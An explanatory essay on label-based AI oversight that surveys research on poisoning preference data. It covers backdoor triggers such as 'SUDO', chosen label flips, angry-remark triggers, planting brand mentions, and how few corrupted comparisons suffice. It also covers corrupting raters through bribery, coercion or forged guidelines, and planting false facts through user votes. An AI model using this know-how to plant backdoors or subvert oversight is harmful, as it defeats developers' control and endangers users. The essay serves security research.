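# Does removing human labels from AI oversight shrink the attack surface or only move it?

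## What are human labels for, and what counts as an attack surface?

In machine learning, a label is a person's judgement about one example, such as that a photo shows a dog, an email is spam, or one answer is better than another. Developers use labels both to train models and to check finished ones. Both uses are forms of label-based oversight, and anyone who can corrupt the labels can exploit them. Some newer methods replace human labels with a training signal from the structure of the data, a model's agreement with itself, or a second model's judgement. This rules out attacks such as bribing the raters. Whether it shrinks the attack surface or only moves it depends on what the labels were used for and what counts as an attack surface.

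### From one comparison to a trained assistant

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and the chatbot drafts two answers. One gives the usual rule and warns that it varies from place to place. The other just says yes. A paid rater reads both and picks the careful one, and that choice is the label.

The standard recipe for turning many such choices into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, and later systems mostly vary their design. They hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and went through three steps:

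1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3, a language model that had so far only learned to continue internet text, to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.
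3. The assistant answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to score higher.

The label does its work in step 2. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ for the one the rater turned down. Training minimizes, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

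The gap between the two scores is the reward model's estimate of the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Suppose the careful answer about the deposit leads by 1, and one more label on that pair arrives. An honest label pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27 (the slope of the loss at that point), while a flipped label pushes it down with a force of 0.73, nearly three times as hard. Labels that contradict what the reward model has already learned move it the most, and the size of the push doesn't depend on who gave the label or why. A single odd label doesn't look suspicious either, since Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

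In step 3 no person reads the answers. The reward model stands in for the raters, and the assistant learns to maximize

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model from step 1. The second term is a leash. It costs the assistant something to drift away from where it started, and β sets how much. That limits how far a reward model can drag the assistant, whether the reward model is honest, mistaken or corrupted. Within the leash, though, a fixed stock of human verdicts settles the score of every answer the assistant will ever try in training, including answers no rater has seen anything like. This is the leverage that makes labels worth attacking.

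Ouyang and colleagues also used labels to evaluate their finished models. Their main measure was how often raters preferred the outputs, on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. As a check, they used a separate group of raters, who came from the same vendors and had not taken the screening test.

The 31,000 prompts in step 3 of this pipeline carried no human labels. Customers had typed them into OpenAI's test page, with a cap of 200 prompts per user. So the classic example of label-based oversight already had a second point of attack, open to far more people than the 40 who gave the verdicts.

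Developers still use this sequence. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same stages, sometimes with a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They add that developers often get the data from third parties and cannot always verify it.

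### Oversight without the rater

Label-free oversight is a loose family. Its members have little in common except that nobody passes a verdict on the individual examples.

Some methods look for consistent answers inside a model. A language model represents each statement as a long list of internal numbers, and a search of those numbers can find a pattern that has opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth should. A related approach looks for the set of answers to many questions that are most consistent with one another by the model's own estimates.

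Another approach has a model answer the same question many times and uses the most common answer as a pseudo-label (a label supplied by a model or algorithm instead of a person). Training then rewards the model for giving that answer.

Self-supervised learning gets its labels from the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the typical case, in which a model is shown part of an example and has to produce the rest. Language models learn this way before any human feedback. Developers also use this method to build encoders, models that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers that other systems use as its description.

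Clustering groups examples by similarity, and anomaly detection learns what normal data look like and flags the rest. Both are much older than chatbots. Security teams have used clustering to sort malicious programs and anomaly detection to watch network traffic, so attackers had reason to target these methods early.

Few of these methods avoid human verdicts entirely. Someone usually has to decide which side of the internal pattern means "true", and people who build a classifier on top of an encoder normally train it on some labeled examples. But these methods need far fewer verdicts, so they don't need a crowd of people to supply them.

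AI judges are a borderline case. A model reads the two answers about the deposit and picks one, and its pick goes into the same formula as the human rater's did. AI judging counts as label-free because no person rules on the individual example, but an attacker can still target the model's verdict. The difference from ordinary RLHF is also smaller than it sounds, because the reward model in step 3 is already a machine that judges answers, although it learned to do so from people.

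### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A system is secure only against particular attackers, and a threat model specifies what those attackers want, what they know and what they can change. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states that any measurement of security is relative to the adversary the designers had in mind.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An attack on availability makes the system useless for everyone. An attack on integrity makes it produce what the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information. Generative systems such as chatbots also face misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions. Corrupting oversight is mostly an attack on integrity, often for the purpose of misuse.

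An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know the training data, the architecture and the settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and can at most send queries. Researchers study white-box attackers to find the worst case. Such attackers are rare in practice, so an attack that needs white-box knowledge should worry a defender less than one that doesn't.

An argument about labels depends on the attacker's capabilities. In the NIST list for predictive systems, an attacker may control some training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code, or may be able to query the model. The remaining entry, "label limit", is odd because it describes a power the attacker lacks, that of setting the labels on the examples they supply.

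Poisoning is an attack during training. In data poisoning, the kind that matters most here, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as they wish. The crudest form is label flipping, which changes an example's label but leaves the example itself alone. A backdoor is subtler because the model behaves normally until its input contains a signal the attacker chose, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker picked. Vassilev and colleagues cite an early demonstration, BadNets (2017), in which researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. For a chatbot, the trigger can be a phrase, such as the one Sanderson and colleagues used, "I need an honest answer, no games."

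A backdoor requires more from the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone has to present the trigger once the model is in use. An attacker who is also a customer can easily do this.

In a clean-label attack, every corrupted example still carries a correct label. Vassilev and colleagues define it as poisoning in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, since an honest labeler gives a doctored example its ordinary label. In their malware detection example, anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect suspicious programs, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process decides whether the file counts as malicious. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also set the labels, but Vassilev and colleagues call the assumptions behind them more realistic.

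Even where labels exist, an attacker may not need them. Removing labels altogether means the label limit no longer restricts anyone, because every attacker is then in the position of the person who wrote the file. Vassilev and colleagues write that data poisoning in general applies to all ways of learning.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's capability by the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, but they calculate that share from different totals. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models in the first stage on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and they give the poisoning rate as a share of those 4,500. A rate of 2% is therefore 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of all the examples used in that stage. Both percentages describe the attack fairly, but they differ by a factor of about five.

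The same paper shows that a training method's apparent robustness can depend heavily on the threat model. Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO, a popular method that scores several of the model's answers to a prompt against one another, because it is robust to preference-data poisoning under their assumptions. That seems right when no preference data come from outside, and it is the simplest form of the argument for dropping labels. But the claim covers only preference data. An attacker might still target the source of the prompts or whatever produces the scores.

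### Measuring the ways in

The phrase "attack surface" comes from software security, where Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced it in 2003, and people use it loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that contained the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited anyone who had. The rest fell into six themes. NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* very broadly, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. That definition is sound but limited, because all one can do with a set of points alone is count them.

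*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) gives a measurable definition of the attack surface as the set of three kinds of resource an attacker needs, written ⟨M, C, I⟩. Methods (M) are the parts of the program that take data in from outside or send data out, such as a function that reads a configuration file. Channels (C) are the means of connecting, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items (I) are stored where both the attacker and the system can reach them, such as files, cookies and database records.

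Each resource then gets a weight, the ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the resource, and effort is the work of getting the access rights to use it. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, calculated these weights for a component of a business platform from the software company SAP. They gave each input parameter a damage value of 35, because SAP's own review had tied parameters to the most severe attacks, and each call to another system a value of 1. A method with two parameters and three such calls therefore has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. If any user of the platform can call the method, effort counts as 1 and the ratio is 73. If only other internal components can, effort counts as 18 and the ratio is about 4. Restricting access reduces the method's weight by a factor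 of 18, even though its code and the damage it could do stay the same.

The change in the whole component is even more relevant to the question about labels. Between its second and third versions, the developers made one public interface internal to reduce risk, which alone would have lowered the total attack surface. But they also added features, and the total rose 13%, from 4,687 to about 5,298.

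The numbers deserve limited trust, partly because choosing the weights takes some judgement. Manadhata and Wing use the measure only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. They warn that a large surface does not mean a system has many flaws, only that any flaws are easier to exploit and do more harm. In an earlier version, described in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2005), they also conceded that two systems may be impossible to rank when, for example, one is better on methods and the other on channels.

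The idea carries over to machine learning if we define the attack surface along the system's data pipeline, as *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* does. "Channel" here means any route by which outside data reach the system, which is broader than the sockets in the original definition. Labels, prompts and scraped web pages are each a channel. Damage is how much of the model's behavior the attacker can change, and how precisely. Effort is how many examples the attacker must control, what access that requires and how much they must know.

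In the InstructGPT pipeline, someone who wanted to corrupt the labels had to join a team of about 40 screened contractors, while someone who wanted to corrupt the prompts needed only access to the test page. Corrupted labels do more damage, though, because labels determine which answers count as good, while prompts determine only what the assistant practises on. Since channels differ in both how easy they are to corrupt and how much damage that does, counting them before and after a change is a poor way to judge whether the attack surface has shrunk.

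### Shrinks, moves or grows

When a developer removes the human verdicts from a label-based system, there are three possible outcomes for the attack surface.

- It shrinks if the label channel goes and no other channel becomes more useful to an attacker.
- It moves if another channel takes over the role the labels had, so that an attacker can reach the old goal by a new route.
- It grows if the channels that remain, or new ones that arrive with the label-free method, offer more damage for less effort.

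Software security has a near precedent. In a chapter of *Moving Target Defense II* (2013), edited by Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, Manadhata considers a defender who deliberately changes a system's attack surface. Switching features off lowers the total. Switching some off and others on may lower it, leave it unchanged or raise it. Adding features without switching any off raises it, and every old attack still works. Manadhata says that a surface has "shifted" whenever at least one resource has been removed or counts for less, and proves that at least one old attack then fails. This condition is weaker than "moves" in the list above because it also covers plain removal. The failure of a known attack on labels is therefore compatible with all three answers.

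Replacing one attack channel with another will seldom leave an attacker with exactly the same opportunities. If the new channel gives the same result for ten times the effort, the surface has moved and the defender is better off. If it gives more control for less work, the defender is worse off, and saying that the surface has moved understates the change. The comparison also has to hold fixed the system's job and the attacker's goal. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, and the same reasoning applies here, because an image encoder and a chatbot differ in too much besides their labels. The goal matters because a change that makes it harder to plant a backdoor may do nothing against an attacker who only wants the system to stop working.

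## How many corrupted preference labels does it take to change a model?

It depends on where the corrupted labels fall as much as on how many there are. The link between score gaps and log odds comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a theory of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If p is the share of raters who pick answer A over answer B, then

p = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), and so r(A) − r(B) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

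Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer A. With enough labels, a reward model will learn a reward gap of log 9 = 2.20. If someone then flips 5% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% and the gap falls to 1.82, so A still wins easily. Random flips pull each share towards 50%, which shrinks the gap but can't reverse a preference unless more than half the labels are flipped.

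An attacker can instead concentrate the flips. Suppose one comparison in 200 has an odd word in its prompt, and the attacker flips every label in that slice. Within the slice, A's share is now 10% and the gap is −2.20, an exact reversal, though the attacker has changed only 0.5% of all labels. The gap is still 2.20 everywhere else. The attack needs some feature that sets the slice apart, and enough examples for the reward model to learn it. We can find out how many are enough only by experiment.

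### A secret word in the prompt

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. The attacker is a rater who writes a harmful request, adds the trigger word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. The attacker wants a model that behaves well until someone types the trigger word, and then complies with any request.

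To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless. In that dataset, the same rater wrote each prompt and judged the answers to it. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to some of the prompts, swapped the verdicts for those prompts, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Very few corrupted labels were enough to change the reward model. Its accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the safer answer the higher score. With 212 corrupted comparisons, or 0.5%, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 43%, which is worse than chance. With 5% corrupted, it fell to 28%. Completely reversing a model that is right 73% of the time would give 27%, so more corruption could hardly have lowered accuracy further. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 74% or 75% throughout,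 so a developer who tested only those would have noticed nothing. The choice of trigger hardly mattered, and a single dollar sign also worked.

Changing the finished assistant took many more corrupted labels. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the corrupted reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for step 3 of the pipeline, and used a clean reward model to score its answers to 224 test prompts. The backdoor appeared only when they had corrupted about 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, and it was stronger at 10%. One test prompt asks whether to run over a person who won't move out of the way of a car. With the trigger added, the larger model replied "Sorry, what was that?" at 4% poisoning and said yes at 5%.

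### Why the second stage resists

A rater who corrupts the reward model has no direct control over step 3, where the assistant writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker can neither supply a harmful answer nor mislabel one, and the reward model can only strengthen behavior that the assistant happens to produce. Triggered prompts are also rare at this stage, making up one in every 200 at 0.5% poisoning. Raising the rate helps the attacker in two ways, because it strengthens the reward model's reversed preference and shows the assistant the trigger more often.

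Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason: RLHF already copes with substantial disagreement among raters, so it also tolerates some false labels. That may be part of the explanation, but their other results point to the model's exposure to the poisoned data. When they ran PPO over the data twice, corrupting 3% of the labels was enough, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. An attack limited to one topic, murder, also worked at 3% but spread little to other kinds of harm.

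Nothing in the training objective itself protects the assistant. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the leash has a known form, in which

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

So a reward gap of 2.20 in favor of a harmful answer multiplies its odds relative to the safe one by exp(2.20/β). With β at 0.1, that is e²², or more than three billion. Perfect optimization would therefore pass the reversed preference on to the assistant. Real training stops far short of that, and the 5% threshold reflects how far one pass of PPO gets on this dataset. A developer who trains for longer should expect a lower threshold.

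The result also assumes that step 3 reuses the prompts from step 2. InstructGPT's step 3 had its own prompts, so a rater would have needed another way to get the trigger into them, such as typing it into the test page as a customer. Reinforcement learning made the attack harder, but it also made the backdoor universal. When Rando and Tramèr used the same corrupted data for supervised training alone, the backdoor didn't carry over to new prompts and topics.

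### Writing the answers as well

An attacker who can add whole comparisons to a public dataset chooses the answers as well as the labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants the model to mention a named entity, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a good or bad light for commercial or political ends. The attack uses no secret trigger word, so every user gets the altered answers.

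They had a language model, PaLM 2, write replies that resembled the preferred reply but worked in the entity. They then built three kinds of comparison:

- The planted reply beats an answer that raters had rejected.
- The planted reply beats one that mentions the entity with the opposite sentiment.
- The rejected answer beats the reply with the opposite sentiment.

They added 3,500 such pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%). They also used the planted replies in the supervised stage. For the last stage they used a simpler method than PPO, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on it.

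After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that mentions were rising and had reached at least 10% of answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On Anthropic's data, each of the six entities was mentioned favorably in at least 95% of answers. That is more than a careful attacker would want, because an assistant that mentions Coca-Cola in every reply is easy to detect. Five of the attempts to plant criticism never exceeded 3%.

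These results fit the explanation of why the second stage is hard to corrupt. The attack succeeded whenever the model already mentioned the entity as intended in more than 5.3% of its answers after the supervised stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model will probably fail unless the clean model already mentions the entity about that often. Planting the replies in the supervised data gives the reward model something to amplify.

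The labels in this attack are often correct. More than half of the comparisons added to the Reddit data paired a fluent planted reply with one that raters had already rejected. A reward model trained on clean data agreed with the labels on such comparisons about 80% of the time for the Reddit data and 58% for Anthropic's. An honest rater might well have given many of the same labels, so the harm comes mostly from the text, and checking the labels one by one would reveal little.

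### Training directly on the comparisons

DPO skips the reward model. It inverts the formula for the ideal policy to compute each answer's score from the assistant itself, as β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), and puts that score into the Bradley–Terry loss. This removes the stage that hindered Rando and Tramèr's attack.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, also added a trigger and flipped labels in the same Anthropic data, but they selected which comparisons to corrupt. They trained a model on clean data, ranked the comparisons by how strongly it favored the response originally labeled as better, and corrupted the top-ranked ones, because a flipped label there has the most effect on training.

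GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, a Llama 2 model trained with 212 corrupted comparisons chosen this way averaged 3.42. With 212 random ones, the average was 2.26, and reaching 3.43 took about 1,700, or 4% of the data. By the paper's other measure, which uses a clean reward model, the 212 chosen comparisons had a somewhat smaller effect than the 1,700 random ones.

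Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their 0.5% for DPO with the 4% or more that PPO needs, but the difference comes from choosing which comparisons to corrupt. With random selection, DPO also needed 4–5%. Rando and Tramèr had tried something similar on their reward models, corrupting only the comparisons with the largest difference in harm, and found it about as effective as random choice. Effective targeting also requires knowledge of the specific model, because the best targets differ from model to model. The top-ranked comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5% with each other.

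Even without a reward model, a model can learn to prefer an answer without reliably producing it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10% poisoned pairs taught two models to favor the attacker's response in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. DPO on clean data can also deactivate a backdoor from the supervised stage, as it did in the experiments of *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

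### Anger as a trigger

A backdoor triggered by a secret word is useful only to someone who knows the word. The backdoor in *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is instead meant to activate when a user expresses anger while making a request with violent intent, so users can trigger it without knowing it exists.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks on topics such as work, sport and family quarrels. They used a language model to turn each remark into a list of numbers, then compressed the lists to their ten main directions of variation. They grouped similar remarks and took the most central one from each group. The attacker appends the selected remarks to violent prompts and swaps which response is labeled as preferred.

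With 1% of the data corrupted and 100 such remarks, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with angry remarks it had never seen. A model poisoned with "SUDO" gave harmful answers to 48% of the same requests, and one poisoned with 100 randomly chosen angry remarks to 62%. So most of the gain comes from using many natural phrases, and the clustering adds about ten points. Clustering mattered more at 10% poisoning, where the rate was 86% with clustered remarks and 63% with random ones.

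The attack also worked with PPO, though slightly less well. On a small Gemma model with 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded on 57% of unseen remarks, compared with 62% with DPO. Success at 1% is consistent with the 5% threshold because Dutta and colleagues targeted only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had already found that narrow backdoors need less poisoned data.

### Flipping labels and nothing else

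In all the attacks described so far, the attacker can write a trigger, a prompt or an answer. Many raters can only choose between two answers and have no say in the text. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably the most realistic case.

Poisoning is also much harder for an attacker who wants broad harm. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts, they had to corrupt 25% of the comparisons, even when they chose the most effective ones to flip. When they chose at random, they had to corrupt 50%. This follows from the Bradley–Terry arithmetic, because without a trigger the false labels compete with honest labels on the same kinds of prompts.

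Less ambitious attacks need fewer corrupted labels. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack that uses safety-related features inside the reward model to choose which labels to flip. Flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the labels made the reward model worse at judging safety but largely preserved its judgement of ordinary chat. A cruder method, which chose labels by reward score, damaged both.

Kusaka and colleagues asked how few label flips a given attack needs. They start from the weighted sum that usually forms a reward model's final step. The model describes an answer y to a prompt x with n numbers, φ(x, y), and scores it as r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where training sets the weights w. Φ is the table whose columns are the differences in φ between the two answers in each of the N comparisons, and θ is the list of N labels, each expressed as the probability that raters prefer the first answer. If φ stays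 fixed, the labels affect the trained weights only through the n totals in Φθ, so two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model.

When N is much larger than n, a great many sets of labels share the same totals, and the attacker can look for the cheapest. If θ_O holds the honest labels and θ_A those of an existing attack, the problem is to find the change ζ that does the following:

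minimize Σ |ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O), with every label still between 0 and 1.

Standard software can solve this. The attacker then rounds the result to whole flips.

Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to an earlier attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. It reduced the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000. It gave no reduction on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. On the largest dataset, the modified attack lengthened answers less than the original had. For the smallest model, the increase was 27% instead of 55%.

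The experiments so far are listed below, with the corruption rate each paper tested or needed. Their goals differ too much to rank them.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Goal | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts with a trigger, labels | Compliance with any harmful request | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the assistant |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers, labels | Praise or criticism of a named entity | 1% and 4.6% |
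| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with trigger | Triggers, labels | Compliance with any harmful request | 0.5% if chosen, 4–5% if random |
| Dutta and colleagues | Angry remarks, labels | Compliance with angry, violent requests | 1% and 10% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | Labels | Harmful answers in general | 25% if chosen, 50% if random |
| *SAFER* | Labels | A reward model that misjudges safety | 0.5–5% |
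| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | Longer answers | 3.5–4.6% |

### Choosing the flips in advance

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) showed that, for one class of models, picking the right labels to flip doesn't require trial and error. It might seem necessary because each flip changes the course of training and so could change the effect of the next flip.

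The class is called log-linear. Such a model describes each answer with a fixed list of features ψ(x, y), and training adjusts only the weights θ (here the model's parameters, no longer the labels):

π(y|x) = exp( θ·ψ(x, y) ) / Σ exp( θ·ψ(x, y′) ), where the sum runs over all possible answers y′.

Two answers to the same prompt have the same denominator, so it cancels in the difference between their log probabilities. That difference is θ·d, where d is the difference between the answers' features and stays fixed during training.

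Let o be +1 if the label favors the first answer and −1 if it favors the second. Let q be the amount by which the model has moved towards the first answer since DPO began, measured as a difference in log probabilities. The DPO loss for this comparison is −log σ(oβq), and its gradient with respect to θ is

- with the honest label: −oβ · σ(−oβq) · d
- with the flipped label: +oβ · σ(oβq) · d

Subtracting the first from the second gives oβ · [ σ(oβq) + σ(−oβq) ] · d. The two terms in brackets always add up to 1, so the shift is oβd. This doesn't depend on the current weights, which entered only through q. In the landlord example, the honest label pushed up with a force of 0.27 and the flipped one pushed down with a force of 0.73. If the gap had been 3 instead of 1, the forces would have been 0.05 and 0.95, which still add up to 1.

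An attacker can therefore work out the effect of every possible flip before training starts. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the attacker chooses target weights θ†, calculates the gradient g† of the loss on the unflipped labels there, and looks for a set of flips that together shift the gradient by −g†. These flips make the gradient at θ† zero. The loss also includes a penalty on large changes to the weights, which gives it a single minimum, so training that runs to completion ends at θ† wherever it starts.

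The attacker must find a set of label flips whose gradient shifts add up to the target vector g†. No known fast method solves every case, and some targets have no solution. A greedy search often works, though. It repeatedly picks the flip whose shift points closest to the needed direction and subtracts that shift from what remains of the target. If every feature vector has length at most 1, a single flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖ / 2β flips. With β at 0.1 and a g† of length 2, that is ten. The loss sums over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar data roughly doubles g† and the minimum number of flips, but the share of labels the attacker must flip stays about the same.

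The same geometry lets a developer prove that no set of K flips can reach a given target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand up to a fixed number of flips.

Yang and colleagues tested the search on 50 real comparisons from Reddit, with features from a small frozen language model. They planted seven flips, calculated the policy that training would then produce, and gave their algorithms only that policy as a target. Both algorithms found exactly those seven flips. The retrained policy was at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. The flips made up 14% of the labels, and planting them guaranteed that a solution existed, so the test confirms that the search works but doesn't show how few labels an attacker would need to reach a target of their own choosing.

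The attacker must also know the features, which change during training in a full language model. There is still an exact formula for how much flipping a label shifts the gradient, but the shift depends on the current weights. An attacker can calculate it at the target weights and find flips that make the gradient zero there, but training isn't guaranteed to reach them. For a reward model that trains only its final layer, the shift is fixed, but the attacker then controls only the reward model and still has to get the effect through step 3.

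## Who can corrupt the labels, and what stops them?

An attacker who knows which labels to flip still needs access to them. Four groups have or can get it: hired raters, the firms that hire them, ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers, and intruders who break into the systems that store the labels. Hired raters can change the labels on their own items, and the text too if their job includes writing. A labeling firm can change any label in a project and the instructions raters follow. Users can write any prompt and give any rating, but they can't write the chatbot's answer. What an intruder can change depends on whose password they stole.

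### Bribes, threats and false instructions

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human overseers themselves as an attack surface. Five of the seven researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper is about people who monitor a running AI system and can overrule it, such as a doctor checking its output, but most of the analysis also applies to people who label data. Each attack removes at least one of the four things an overseer needs: an understanding of what the system is doing, the power to change it, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly.

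Bribery changes what an overseer intends to do. Coercion leaves the overseer's judgement intact, so a threatened rater sees that an answer is bad and approves it anyway. Deception works even on people who are honest and under no threat. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker poses as a technician from the AI provider and persuades staff that certain warnings are only a bug. The equivalent for labels would be a forged update to the rating guidelines, which could cost less than bribery because one message may reach a whole team.

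Technical compromise can corrupt labels without the rater's cooperation. Someone who intercepts the traffic between an overseer and the system can alter what the overseer sees, or alter the verdict on its way back and send a false confirmation. In the second case, the stored label is wrong even if the rater made no mistake. Ditz and colleagues recommend training staff to resist bribery, coercion and deception, and using encryption to protect against interception. They drew these measures from general computer security and leave their effectiveness for oversight to future research.

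### Accounts for rent

The documented fraud at annotation firms is mostly about wages. Outlier, a platform owned by the labeling company Scale AI, pays workers according to the country they sign up from, so a European or American account is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. One man, who wanted to open an account with a reporter's Spanish phone number and ID, said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Another offered a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters also paid $100 for an account that never arrived. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling accounts, about 40 of which have since been taken down for breaking the site's rules.

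Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates suspicious accounts. But a check at sign-up establishes who opened an account and gives little evidence of who is using it a month later.

Quality control has failed in simpler ways too. According to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarized, contributors to a Scale AI project for Google in 2023 and 2024 submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. Many of them still got paid. If the checks missed gibberish, they probably would have missed carefully falsified labels as well.

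These people wanted money, and none of the reports describes anyone trying to steer a model. But the reports do show that an outsider could obtain a rater's account, and perhaps dozens of them.

### The firm in the middle

A labeling firm decides who sees which item, passes on the instructions and delivers the finished labels. In June 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) relayed a Business Insider investigation which found that Scale AI had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs, some of which were editable. If the editable files included rating guidelines, a stranger could have shifted the verdicts of a whole team of honest raters by changing one sentence.

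Employees also have wide access. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported that Scale AI sued Mercor that September, alleging that a former Scale executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. The allegation concerns trade secrets, not tampering with labels.

The most serious known intrusion hit Mercor, which recruits experts to train models for OpenAI and others, in spring 2026. Someone had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives software a single interface to many language models. Mercor was one of thousands of firms affected, Suzanne Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. TechInformed reports that the malware searched for cloud credentials, access keys and database passwords. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026),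 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a company spokesman confirmed in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

All of this concerns copying data, whereas corrupting labels requires write access. A stolen database password may well give both read and write access, though, and an intruder who quietly changed a few hundred verdicts would attract less attention than one who publicly claimed to have stolen terabytes of data.

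### Anyone with a vote button

Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and some developers train on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harm one user could do with prompts and votes alone. Users can vote only on answers the model writes, so someone who wants it to treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real can't upvote that claim if the model never makes it.

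To plant a false fact, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads, the model should say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails, that no such species is known. The attacker upvotes the first answer and downvotes the second. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with the question the attacker is targeting, "What is a wag?", so that the model learns to associate the planted answer with it.

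The coin is there for a reason. If the model gives the planted answer with probability p, the attacker gets to upvote it in a fraction p of attempts, and at the start of training each upvote pushes the model by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The expected push is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p),

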